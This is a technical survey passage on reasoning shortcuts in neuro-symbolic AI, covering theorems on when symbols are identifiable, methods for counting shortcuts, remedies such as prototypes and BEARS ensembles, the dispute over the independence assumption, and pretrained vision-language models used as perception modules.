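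A shared digit reader eliminates all the shortcuts for digit sums, provided the training data contains every pair. When both images show the digit d, the sum is 2d, and the reader gives both images the same value, so that value has to be d. This argument fails for XOR, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 have the same label. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth generalized the argument in 2023. If a pair of identical symbols has a different label for each symbol, a shared extractor with low label error must also have low symbol error. The guarantee weakens as the number of images per example grows. A reader that confuses two digits 1% of the time misreads both images of a matching pair in the same way only about once in 10,000 pairs, so a reader with a label error of 0.01% can have a symbol error of about 1%.

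### Why training cannot tell the maps apart

Training in DeepProbLog raises the total probability of the symbol combinations that fit each label. Marconato and colleagues proved that this total reaches its maximum on a set of examples if and only if the extractor gives no probability to combinations that contradict an example's label. How the extractor divides the probability among the remaining combinations does not affect the total.

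For an image of a pedestrian with the label "stop", the extractor can assign probability 1 to a pedestrian and 0 to a red light, or the reverse. It can also assign 1 to a pedestrian and 0.5 to a red light. In all three cases the probability of "stop" is exactly 1, so the error is zero and the gradient does not change the extractor. Adding more scenes of the same kinds does not help.

Changing the type of inference layer does not remove these shortcuts either. Probabilistic logic, fuzzy logic and abductive learning all return the label the rules prescribe when the extractor is certain of its symbols. So if an extractor maps each combination of true symbols to one definite combination of predicted symbols, its labels are correct under all three methods or under none. The methods can differ in how they treat uncertain symbols and in how often training ends in a particular shortcut.

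The overview by Marconato and colleagues traces the number of shortcuts to four properties of a task, all of which appear in the counting formula:

- **The rules.** If the label for two bits is 2 × the first bit + the second, every pair has its own label, and no shortcut is possible. If the label is "at least one bit is 1", three pairs share a label.
- **The combinations in the training data.** In MNIST-EvenOdd, adding the pairs 6 + 6 and 5 + 5 would fix b for the even digits and its counterpart for the odd ones, and all 35 shortcuts would disappear.
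- **The training objective.** A shortcut that reads two different digits as the same symbol survives if only the sum matters. It fails if the system also has to redraw each image from its symbol.
- **The freedom of the extractor.** Reading each bit separately reduces the XOR count from 15 to 1.

Weaker labels make the problem worse. Marra and colleagues describe a version of the digit task in which the system gets three images and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 always satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

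### When a count of zero guarantees correct symbols

The count covers only maps that send each combination of true symbols to one definite combination. An extractor can also mix several maps, for example by reporting a pedestrian as a red light half the time. Bortolotti and others proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a count of zero rules out these mixtures too. Any model that fits the labels as well as possible has then learned the correct symbols. The theorem assumes the following:

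- The label depends on the image only through the true symbols, and the rules describe this dependence correctly.
- Every image has one definite combination of true symbols. A photograph too dark to show the colour of a traffic light breaks this assumption.
- Every combination of symbols has exactly one label. The one-way version of the traffic rule, which leaves the answer open on a clear road, breaks this assumption.
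- The inference layer loses confidence when the extractor hesitates between combinations with different labels. If the extractor gives 0.7 to a combination that means "stop" and 0.3 to one that means "go", the layer must not be as sure of its answer as it would be with a definite combination.

Weighted model counting meets the last condition, since it would give "stop" a probability of 0.7 here. Fuzzy logic meets it with suitable operators. Without this condition, a mixture of two wrong maps could predict every label correctly even though each map alone gets some wrong.

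The theorem also assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible fit, so it does not establish how much data a real system needs. Its main limitation is that the count is rarely zero. With an unrestricted extractor, the count is zero only if every combination of symbols occurs in training and has its own label. The traffic task has eight combinations and two labels, so no choice of rules can meet this condition.

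He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, reach a similar result by treating the labels as constraints on what the symbols can mean. A system can learn a task's symbols if and only if exactly one assignment of meanings satisfies the constraints. If several do, the expected symbol error as the data grows depends on how much those assignments disagree. The error is therefore much lower when they differ only in one rare symbol than when they differ in every symbol.

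### Unbounded concept error at zero label error

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, study how much error reasoning shortcuts can cause. They define the shortcut risk as the error on the symbols minus the error on the labels. They relate this risk to the complexity of the rules, meaning the average number of symbol combinations that a label rules out.

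In the traffic task, "stop" rules out two of the eight combinations and "go" rules out six. If half the training images have each label, the complexity is 4. The maximum is 7, when every label leaves only one combination possible.

Yang and colleagues proved that if the complexity is below its maximum and the extractor can be any function, some extractor has zero label error and infinite symbol error. The proof requires only one label that fits more than one combination of symbols. The extractor gives all its probability to a wrong combination with that label, so the label is correct but the true combination has probability zero.

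"Infinite" refers to the usual training measure, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. It is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 13.8 for one in a million, and unlike the share of wrong symbols, it has no upper limit. A network that is completely certain of a wrong symbol on one image in a thousand has an infinite average error, so this can result from a rare confusion as well as a general one. The theorem also proves only that a bad extractor exists, not that training will find it. The same paper proves finite bounds for extractors that are pretrained on the symbols or kept from becoming too confident, two of the remedies researchers have tried.

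### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

Takemura and colleagues turn the question of whether shortcuts exist into a constraint problem that existing solvers can handle. Each network output is an unknown whose possible values are the symbols it might stand for, and each training label, with its rule, becomes a constraint. The solver then looks for a solution other than the intended one. If there is none, there are no shortcuts.

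One way to look for shortcuts is to swap two symbols and check whether the constraints still hold. They do when pedestrians and red lights are swapped. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, every swap breaks a constraint, provided each symbol belongs to exactly one output. But a task can have shortcuts even when every swap does. In their example, three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each output to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping 0 and 1 gives 1, 0, 2, which breaks the first constraint, and the other two swaps fail too. Rotating all three symbols to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 satisfies every constraint, but swapping two symbols at a time doesn't reveal these shortcuts.

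They also show that no quick method is likely to determine, for every task, whether it has shortcuts. A single wrong assignment is enough to prove that a task has shortcuts, and checking it is easy. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is hard for the same reason that exact weighted model counting is slow.

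On small tasks the search is nevertheless fast. Takemura and colleagues used a solver for answer set programming on eight tasks, and each search took about half a second or less. They ran it once with no restriction on the assignments and once with the requirement that different outputs have different meanings. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Shortcuts, any assignment | Shortcuts, different meanings only |
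|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits, one shared reader | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3, 2 + 4 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR: comparing two objects by colour, shape, material and size | At least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

In MNIST-Half, one shortcut reads a 2 as 3, a 3 as 2 and a 4 as 3. The sums 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 still come to 5 and 6, but 2 and 4 now share the symbol 3, which the added requirement forbids. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the one remaining shortcut reads every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even.

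The search stopped after 10,000 solutions, so the true numbers for BDD-OIA could be far higher. They could also be lower for the real data set, because Takemura and colleagues represented the driving and object tasks with only two to eight invented examples each, and adding examples can only remove shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues explain many shortcuts by symmetry. A relabelling of the symbols is a symmetry if it turns every valid assignment into another valid one. Xu objects that their definition uses one set of values for all outputs, whereas CLE4EVR has separate values for colour, shape, material and size, and BDD-OIA has twenty independent yes-or-no symbols. If the definition is applied to CLE4EVR by padding all the sets to the same size, symmetry appears not to explain 90.91% of pairs of solutions. When Xu uses a separate relabelling for each output, the unexplained share falls to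 0%. The correction matters when treating symmetric shortcuts as a single failure, but it does not affect the search for shortcuts with unrestricted assignments, which does not use symmetry.

### Which shortcuts networks actually learn

The theorems list possible shortcuts, but a network may learn none of them. Xu trained networks to read digits in arithmetic tasks, using only the results as labels and running each task ten times. Xu then looked for examples where a network misread a digit but still got the right answer. These include single misread images as well as consistent wrong mappings of digits.

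There were 94 such errors in 40,000 evaluations, all in multiplication when the answer was 0. They occurred there because 0 × 7 and 0 × 3 are both 0, so the other digit does not affect the answer once one image shows a zero. None of the errors occurred for the 48 possible answers that Xu's theory classifies as safe. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0, all the errors moved to 7.

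Chance misreadings would also cluster at zero, the only place where they can go unnoticed. Xu estimated from each network's error rates that independent misreadings would produce 6.2 such cases per run. The networks produced 9.4, and all ten runs exceeded their estimates, so training on labels added errors beyond those expected by chance. Under another reading of the same theory, twelve more answers were ambiguous, but no network made this kind of error on any of them.

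These results, with one error in several hundred evaluations, are much milder than those for BDD-OIA. The arithmetic tasks use clean images of separate digits, and each arithmetic result narrows down the possible digits considerably. In the driving task, the network has to learn twenty-one symbols in crowded scenes from a handful of actions. The count of possible shortcuts is therefore a better guide to where the labels leave the symbols undetermined than to how often a trained network will get them wrong.

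### What shortcuts leave unharmed

A system with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without, as long as new data resembles the training data and the rules stay the same. For example, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light still stops. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their overview that shortcuts are no obstacle in applications where labels only need to be accurate and comply with the rules.

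If the inference layer stays in place after training, the labels remain consistent with the rules, but only as applied to the learned symbols, whatever those symbols respond to. The ambulance still obeys its rule when it drives at a pedestrian, because its pedestrian symbol is off.

Reasoning shortcuts cause problems when someone relies on the symbols themselves. A person who asks why the car stopped gets the answer "red light" on a street without traffic lights. Reusing the symbols for another task can also fail. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. It trains on grey and red objects, and later on green and blue ones. It can reach perfect accuracy on both sets with only two symbols, for example one for grey and green and another for red and blue. With those symbols, it wrongly judges a grey object and a green one to be the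 same colour.

Safety checks have the same weakness. An engineer can prove mathematically that a car always stops when its pedestrian symbol is on, but the proof remains valid even if the symbol responds to red lights instead of pedestrians.

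## Ways to prevent and detect reasoning shortcuts, 2023–2026

Researchers have mostly tried to prevent reasoning shortcuts by adding information during training that rules out wrong interpretations of the symbols. Where this is impractical, a system can at least report low confidence in the symbols whose meaning its training did not determine.

### Finding shortcuts

Label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut, because shortcuts produce correct labels. If people have labelled the symbols in a set of test images, developers can measure how often the extractor gets each symbol right. They can also measure collapse, the share of the available symbols that the extractor never uses. In MNIST-EvenOdd, for example, a digit reader can get every training sum right by reading 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reading 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reading 4 and 9 as 7. It uses only three of the ten digits, so its collapse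 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A digit reader that shuffled the ten digits without merging any would have a collapse of 0, so this measure misses some shortcuts.

Developers who lack symbol labels can train several systems and compare them. If the systems agree on the task labels but not on the symbols, at least one has learned a shortcut. If they also agree on the symbols, the evidence is weaker, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

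In 2024, Samuele Bortolotti and others published rsbench, a benchmark suite for measuring the quality of symbols. Its tasks include MNIST-EvenOdd, the driving videos of BDD-OIA, and Kand-Logic, which requires recognising logical patterns in the shapes and colours of simple figures. The suite also contains countrss, a tool that researchers can run before training a network to estimate how many shortcuts a task allows.

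Counting reasoning shortcuts one by one is practical only for the smallest tasks. Three yes-or-no symbols have 8 combinations and therefore 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible maps from true to learned symbols. Five symbols have about 10⁴⁸. As Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview, the tool countrss represents each map as a table of zeros and ones. For the traffic task, the table has a row for each true value, such as "red light" or "no pedestrian", and a column for each value the extractor can report. The tool then builds a logical formula whose solutions are the tables that keep every label correct. These include the table that swaps red lights and pedestrians. The formula rules out a table that reports red lights correctly but never reports a pedestrian, because the car would drive on in scenes with only a pedestrian.

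An approximate counting program then estimates the number of solutions, with a known probability of being close to the true number. The method assumes that the extractor processes each object separately, since the formula would otherwise be far too large. The search by Takemura and colleagues, described in the previous section, complements this method because it can prove that a task has no shortcuts.

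### Symbol labels, extra tasks and stricter rules

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, which raised the symbol score on BDD-OIA from 39.4% to 60.5% in the 2023 tests. Labelling is expensive, and labels for some combinations of symbols may not fix the others. An extractor that looks at the whole scene could learn the labelled combinations and still misread the rest, and BDD-OIA's symbols have more than a million combinations. Pretrained vision models can supply labels more cheaply, but they also make mistakes. In systems that learn both symbols and rules, the rules can still be wrong even when labels make the symbols accurate.

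Another remedy is to train the same symbols on several tasks. For example, each street scene might be labelled with the correct decision for both an ordinary car and an ambulance on a call. The ambulance stops only for pedestrians, so its label determines the pedestrian symbol in every scene. The car's label determines the red-light symbol in scenes without a pedestrian. If there is a pedestrian, both vehicles stop whatever the light shows, so their labels don't determine the red-light symbol, and it stays ambiguous unless the extractor recognises lights and pedestrians separately.

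Some pairs of tasks prevent reasoning shortcuts better than others. Marconato and colleagues consider a digit reader that learns only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the four images as 3, 6, 4 and 1. Adding a label for whether the first digit is greater than the second does not exclude this reading, because 3 is less than 6 and 4 is greater than 1, just as 4 is less than 5 and 3 is greater than 2. Adding the product instead does exclude it, since 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. The reader could still swap 4 with 5, which changes neither the sum nor the product, although the overview concludes that only the correct reading remains. Using the comparison along with the sum and product rules out such swaps and leaves only the correct digits.

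Each extra task needs its own labels, and a suitable task may not exist. Developers can also make the rules stricter, which needs no new labels. The overview's example is a rule that a red and a green light cannot both be on. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights would break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears next to a green light. But the traffic label does not depend on the green light, so the extractor could satisfy the new rule by never reporting one. The rule therefore helps only if something else, such as labels, fixes the meaning of "green light". Developers also cannot add constraints to a rule like addition without changing its meaning. The overview lists no experiment that tests this remedy.

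Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put the rules and constraints into a single matrix that the network trains against. They confirmed experimentally that how symbolic knowledge is coupled to the network plays a critical part in reducing shortcuts.

### Remedies that need no extra labels

An extractor that processes each object separately cannot confuse one object with another or swap the two digits of a sum. It also needs less data, because it can use the same network for every object. But the objects have to be located first, which is easy for two separate digit images and hard for a street scene, where an object detector introduces its own errors. On the Kandinsky task, which resembles Kand-Logic, separate processing did not remove all shortcuts.

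Reconstruction adds a second network that redraws the image from the symbols. If the extractor reads both 0 and 6 as 3, the second network cannot determine which digit to draw, and training penalises the error. This discourages merging digits but still allows any relabelling that keeps them distinct. In MNIST-EvenOdd, only one of the 35 shortcuts is such a relabelling. Reconstruction also makes the system larger and harder to train, and it is impractical for street scenes, where the system would first have to isolate each pedestrian from the background.

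Contrastive learning has a similar effect and is easier to train. It rewards the extractor for giving the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image and different symbols to different images. The alterations must not change which symbol is correct, as turning a 6 upside down would.

An entropy term rewards the extractor for using all the symbols about equally often across a batch of images. It takes very little compute, but it does not specify which symbol belongs to which image, and nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

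Smoothing limits how much probability the extractor can assign to any one reading. This rules out shortcuts that require certainty, but an extractor can still predict the label perfectly by splitting its probability evenly between two wrong readings that both yield the correct label.

If training has only shuffled the symbols, developers can rename them afterwards using a few labelled images. If the extractor has merged two symbols, such as 0 and 6, renaming cannot separate them. Methods that prevent merging are therefore useful even when the symbols remain shuffled.

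### Prototypes built from a few labelled images

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use far fewer labels. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the prototype of a symbol is the average of these lists for the few images labelled with that symbol. The system applies softmax to the negative squared distances between a new image's list and the prototypes, so symbols with closer prototypes get higher probabilities. For example, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 give probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

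The network learns to classify the labelled images and to satisfy the rules on all the others. Because the probabilities come from distances, a rule mostly affects the symbols that the image already resembles. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's example, the image shows a dog, and the rules are that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. The strength of the learning signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network it is about 1.0 for all four.

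One labelled image per symbol can provably reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every image in which those symbols occur. The proof assumes that each symbol's images form a separate cluster in the network's representation, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for "road clear" in a street scene.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared the remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd in three hybrid systems. The table gives the F1 score for recognising the digits, where 1 is perfect:

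| Added to the training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy term and labels | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

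Reconstruction, the entropy term and the labels all failed when used alone, with one partial exception. The labels' failure is surprising because they should leave no shortcut for a single reader that handles each image separately. Knowing the 4 determines the 6 and the 8 through their sums, and these determine the 0 and the 2. The 9 determines the odd digits in the same way. Yet DeepProbLog scored 0.01 with a collapse of 0.70, the same collapse as the reader that uses only 3, 5 and 7. Either the extractor had more freedom than a single shared reader, or training settled on a poor solution when a better one existed. Counting possible shortcuts would not reveal the second problem.

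The labels also take far more work than the prototypes. A 4 or a 9 occurs in four of the eight kinds of pair, so someone has to label an image in about half of the training examples, while the prototypes need only ten images in total.

On Kand-Logic, one labelled image per symbol raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 0.25 to 0.94. Most of this gain came from the labels rather than the prototypes, because an ordinary extractor pretrained on the same images and altered copies of them scored 0.91. The same pretraining gave only 0.55 on MNIST-EvenOdd. The method also needs an example of every symbol. When the researchers left one Kand-Logic symbol without an example and placed its prototype at random among the known ones, the score fell to 0.65. With two such symbols, it was 0.42.

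The method did much less for BDD-OIA. With 126 images labelled for all 21 symbols, the symbol score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.15, so the improvement is uncertain. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. The baseline of 0.08 is far below the 39.4% in the 2023 tests, so the two experiments are not comparable. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, none of the remedies tested on BDD-OIA, including full symbol labels, removed all its shortcuts.

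*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a search over the symbol assignments that fit the label. Its system, Soft-PNet, uses a solver or generator to build a stored collection of valid assignments. For each training example, it picks several that fit the label and scores them with the prototypes. Suppose two digit images are labelled with their sum, 10, and the prototypes give the pairs (4, 6), (2, 8) and (3, 7) probabilities of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, so the training target for the first image is a 4 with probability 0.75, a 2 with 0.15 and a 3 with 0.10. The system keeps replacing candidates with variants, favouring those to which the prototypes assign higher probability.

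The rules only determine which assignments enter the collection, so the training objective is the same for every task. An earlier method that used the same search without prototypes recognised 27% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd and 32% in 4 × 4 visual Sudoku. Soft-PNet, using one labelled image per digit and altered copies of it, recognised 96% and 99%. It was about as accurate as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's system and took up to 50% less time per pass through the data. All three of its test tasks use digits or simple figures, so it is unknown whether the method works on photographs.

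### Low confidence where the symbols are ambiguous

When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a system can still be useful if its confidence reflects the ambiguity. A person could then rely on the green-light symbol and distrust the other two. Ordinary hybrid systems do not behave this way. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that DeepProbLog's calibration error for symbols, the average gap between how confident it is and how often it is right, was 69% on MNIST-Half and 84% on BDD-OIA. For the labels on MNIST-Half the error was only 2%, so the system's confidence in its answers would have given users no warning that its symbols were unreliable.

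BEARS replaces the extractor with a group of extractors and averages their predictions. Suppose one extractor labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another labels both as "pedestrian". Both always stop the car correctly. In either scene, their average gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each. Both extractors identify green lights the same way, so confidence there stays high.

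BEARS trains the extractors one after another. Each is trained to predict the labels, with a reward for assigning symbols differently from the earlier extractors and a penalty for being too certain. In theory the group may need as many extractors as there are shortcuts, but five to ten were enough in the experiments. Training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors.

| Calibration error for symbols, DeepProbLog | Alone | Ordinary group of extractors | BEARS |
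|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, digit pairs from training | 69% | 64% | 37% |
| MNIST-Half, new digit pairs | 87% | 77% | 38% |
| BDD-OIA | 84% | 79% | 58% |

The ordinary ensemble, which lacks the reward for disagreeing about symbols, helped little, so most of the improvement comes from that reward. BEARS increased the calibration error for labels on familiar MNIST-Half pairs from 2% to 9%. An error of 58% on BDD-OIA is still very large, and BEARS does not correct any symbols.

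BEARS shows which symbols to label. In a test on the Kandinsky task, the researchers gave DeepProbLog ten labelled red squares, then requested labels for the objects it was least certain about. With uncertainty estimates from BEARS, DeepProbLog recognised more than 90% of the symbols after 50 requests. When its own confidence guided the requests, recognition levelled off at about 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects.

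### Why independent predictions cannot express the doubt

A group of extractors is necessary because most hybrid systems predict each symbol independently. Suppose a scene has the label "stop", and the readings "red light only" and "pedestrian only" are equally likely. An extractor with two independent outputs can only set both to 0.5. It then gives "neither" and "both" a probability of 0.25 each, so the probability of "stop" is 0.75. If the system could assign 0.5 directly to each of the two readings, "stop" would have a probability of 1.

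Training on the label pushes the probability of "stop" from 0.75 towards 1. If the outputs r for the red light and p for the pedestrian are independent, this probability is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), which reaches 1 only if r or p is 1. The extractor therefore has to become certain of at least one symbol, although the label does not determine which one.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this holds generally. An independent extractor fits a label perfectly only if it is certain about enough symbols to settle the label by themselves. For sums of two digits, it has to be certain of both. If it gives a 4 and a 5 equal probability for each of two images labelled 9, only two of the four equally likely pairs have the right sum, so the label has a probability of 0.5. The perfect solutions, such as (4, 5) and (5, 4),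 are also isolated from one another. An extractor that has settled on the wrong pair has to pass through worse solutions to reach the right one, and training tends not to do this.

### The dispute over independence

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disputed this diagnosis. The 2024 article uses a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. Faronius and Dos Martires represented each lamp with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained DeepProbLog on pairs labelled as permitted or forbidden. With independent predictions, it learned to read the digits almost perfectly. When they left out the forbidden pairs, as the 2024 article had done, it predicted both lamps off for every input. They concluded that the missing examples caused the false certainty.

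A network that chooses directly among the four combinations of lamps, and so does not assume independence, did worse. It assigned the same combination to all permitted pairs. Whichever output starts out slightly more probable gets more of the learning signal and eventually takes over, an effect known as winner-take-all.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the traffic-light task has no shortcuts for a network that reads each digit separately. A forbidden pair can only be two 1s, so these examples show the network what a 1 looks like. The XOR task, whose label says whether two digits differ, gives no such clue. They trained an independent extractor on it 20 times. Every run learned the labels, but 11 runs read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The article proves that independent extractors can spread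 their probability over several shortcuts only when the readings differ in symbols that do not affect the label at all.

It also tests alternatives. A joint network chooses among the four combinations of two digits, and a sequential network predicts one digit and takes it into account when predicting the other. The researchers trained each with the usual objective and with one that rewards equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the label:

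| Extractor and objective | Digits read correctly, traffic-light task | Calibration error for digits, XOR task |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| Joint, usual | 69.3% | 45.0% |
| Joint, equal probabilities | 75.7% | 6.6% |
| Sequential, usual | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| Sequential, equal probabilities | 88.8% | 10.2% |

On XOR, the sequential network trained with the usual objective was as overconfident as the independent one, so removing independence is not enough. The objective that rewards equal probabilities made both networks much better calibrated on XOR. On the traffic-light task, where the data identifies the digits and doubt is unnecessary, the same objective raised the joint network's accuracy slightly but lowered the sequential network's from 99.9% to 88.8%. A designer therefore has to know, or guess, whether a task has shortcuts before choosing the objective.

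Both sides have a point, because they tested different tasks. Independent predictions caused no trouble when the labels identified the symbols but produced confident errors when they did not. Both sides also have a point about what such systems can express. Faronius and Dos Martires point out that DeepProbLog can represent dependent symbols even though its basic random facts are independent. For the scene labelled "stop", a programmer could add a hidden fact with probability 0.5, a rule that there is a red light if the fact is true, and a rule that there is a pedestrian if it is false. The two readings then have equal probability, and "stop" has a probability of 1. The 2025 article accepts this but notes that the programs in standard benchmarks are fixed and contain no such facts.

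Marra and colleagues call independence "a modelling choice, not a general requirement" of hybrid systems, and argue that the negative results apply only to models that impose it.

Inference usually takes more computation when symbols are not assumed to be independent. NeSyDM, a system by van Krieken and others, reduces this computation with a diffusion model, a network that produces its output in several steps. It starts with all symbols hidden and reveals a few at a time, using the revealed ones to predict the rest. The predictions within each step are independent, so existing inference methods still work, while the final symbols can depend on one another. NeSyDM trains one extractor instead of a group, and Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that it matched or improved on BEARS in calibration and in recognising symbols out of distribution.

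## Pretrained vision-language models as the perception stage, 2022–2026

Reasoning shortcuts arise because the extractor has to learn what its symbols mean from the rules and the final labels. Since 2022, researchers have often avoided this training by using pretrained vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. These models have learned from very large collections of images and text, so they link the words "red light" to pictures of red lights before they are given any traffic rules. A developer can prompt a model with an image and a question in ordinary words, then pass its reply to an inference layer.

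The rules then have no influence on the symbols. Training cannot reinforce a misreading that leads to a right answer, but it also cannot correct one, so the system is limited by how well the model already recognizes its inputs.

### Programs that call vision models

NS-VQA's question parser and object detector both needed training, and its operations covered only simple scenes. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) replaced both with pretrained models. Its system, VisProg, gives the language model GPT-3 a few instructions paired with hand-written programs, followed by a new instruction, and GPT-3 writes the program for it. Putting examples in the prompt this way is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights.

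GPT-3 writes a program without access to the image, and each line of the program calls one of 20 modules. Some modules are neural networks that find objects or answer simple questions about an image, and others are ordinary functions that crop or count. For example, to determine whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people wearing helmets, the program finds the people, crops the part of the image to their left, checks it for a small truck, and returns "left" or "right".

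On a sample of GQA's questions about photographs, VisProg scored 50.5% when five runs voted on each answer, and 48.2% with a single run and randomly chosen examples. ViLT, the question-answering network that VisProg calls, scored 47.8% alone, so breaking the questions into steps helped only a little. VisProg's clearer advantage is that people can inspect every step. Gupta and Kembhavi manually checked about 100 cases per task and found that wrong programs were the main source of error on GQA, affecting 16% of the cases. Users can also reword an instruction once they see which step failed, for example by asking for a "kitchen appliance" instead of an "item". On a task of finding and naming people and objects, rewording raised the F1 score from 63.7% to 75.7%.

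*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) has a language model write ordinary Python code. The prompt describes the available functions, such as one that finds all objects matching a phrase, but omits their code. Asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the model wrote a program that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children. With eight muffins and two children, the answer was 4. Python also supplies the loops, conditions and tests on "all" objects that NS-VQA's fixed set of operations lacked.

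ViperGPT found the object described by a phrase 72.0% of the time on the RefCOCO test, compared with 55.0% for its object detector alone. On GQA it scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, the question-answering model it calls. Networks trained for these tasks did much better, scoring 94.0% on RefCOCO and 72.1% on GQA.

Surís and colleagues' claim that running the program in Python makes the system faithful "by construction" holds for the division but not for the counts. If the detector misses one of eight muffins, the program divides seven by two, rounds down and returns 3 with no warning.

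Some later work has gone back to training. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) trains the vision models inside VisProg's programs, starting with programs that call a vision model once and working up to four calls. Training that relies on final answers brings back the risk of shortcuts.

### Measuring perception separately from reasoning

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to describe the image in words and a language model to answer the question from that description alone. When the language model is held fixed, differences in the final score between vision-language models reflect differences in perception.

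When GPT-3.5 answered a set of difficult visual questions using descriptions written by LLaVA-NeXT, it scored 44.0% with the version built on a 34-billion-parameter language model and 42.7% with the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger language model therefore added little to perception. Most small vision-language models did better when GPT-3.5 took over the reasoning, but GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did worse.

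Putting the image into words lost very little accuracy in itself. GPT-4o scored 61% when it described the image and then answered from its description, and 61.6% when it answered directly from the image. But the description has to suit the question. GPT-4o's descriptions led to a score of 48.4% with one general instruction and 54.5% with an instruction written for each question. A general description, like a fixed list of symbols, can leave out the detail that a question depends on.

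### Trained and prompted extractors compared

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that prompting should largely replace training through rules. They compared prompted models with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train their networks through a program. With both prompting and training, a hand-written program computes the answer from the symbols. The prompts included two to nine examples.

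The five tasks were adding five handwritten digits, evaluating a handwritten expression with three digits and two operators, working out how two people in a short text are related (the CLUTRR data set), answering CLEVR questions, and identifying a plant from a photograph of a leaf. The table shows three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and the best prompted model for each task:

| Task | Best trained system | Qwen, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 72 billion | Best prompted model |
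|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit sums | 97.5% | 7.5% | 59.5% | 79.0% | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Family relationships | 40.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% (Qwen) |
| CLEVR | 75.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% (Qwen) |
| Leaves | 82.3% | 21.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |

Stein and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training shrinks as models grow. This holds on every task for the Qwen models, but not for every model family. On handwritten arithmetic, InternVL 2.5 scored 14% at 38 billion parameters and 0% at 78 billion. The CLEVR result is also less impressive given that NS-VQA, which had concept supervision, reached 99.8% in 2018.

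The remaining gap on digit sums comes from small differences in single-digit accuracy that accumulate over five digits. A system that gets 97.5% of the sums right reads about 99.5% of single digits correctly, and one that gets 86.0% right reads about 97% correctly.

Prompted models were less sensitive to changes in the images. When the researchers added 3% random noise to the pixels, the trained systems lost 21 percentage points on handwritten arithmetic and 11 on leaves, while the prompted ones lost 6 on each. The trained systems still scored higher on both tasks after these losses. On digit sums, however, the trained system fell below the prompted one even when the noise was too weak to make the digits hard to read.

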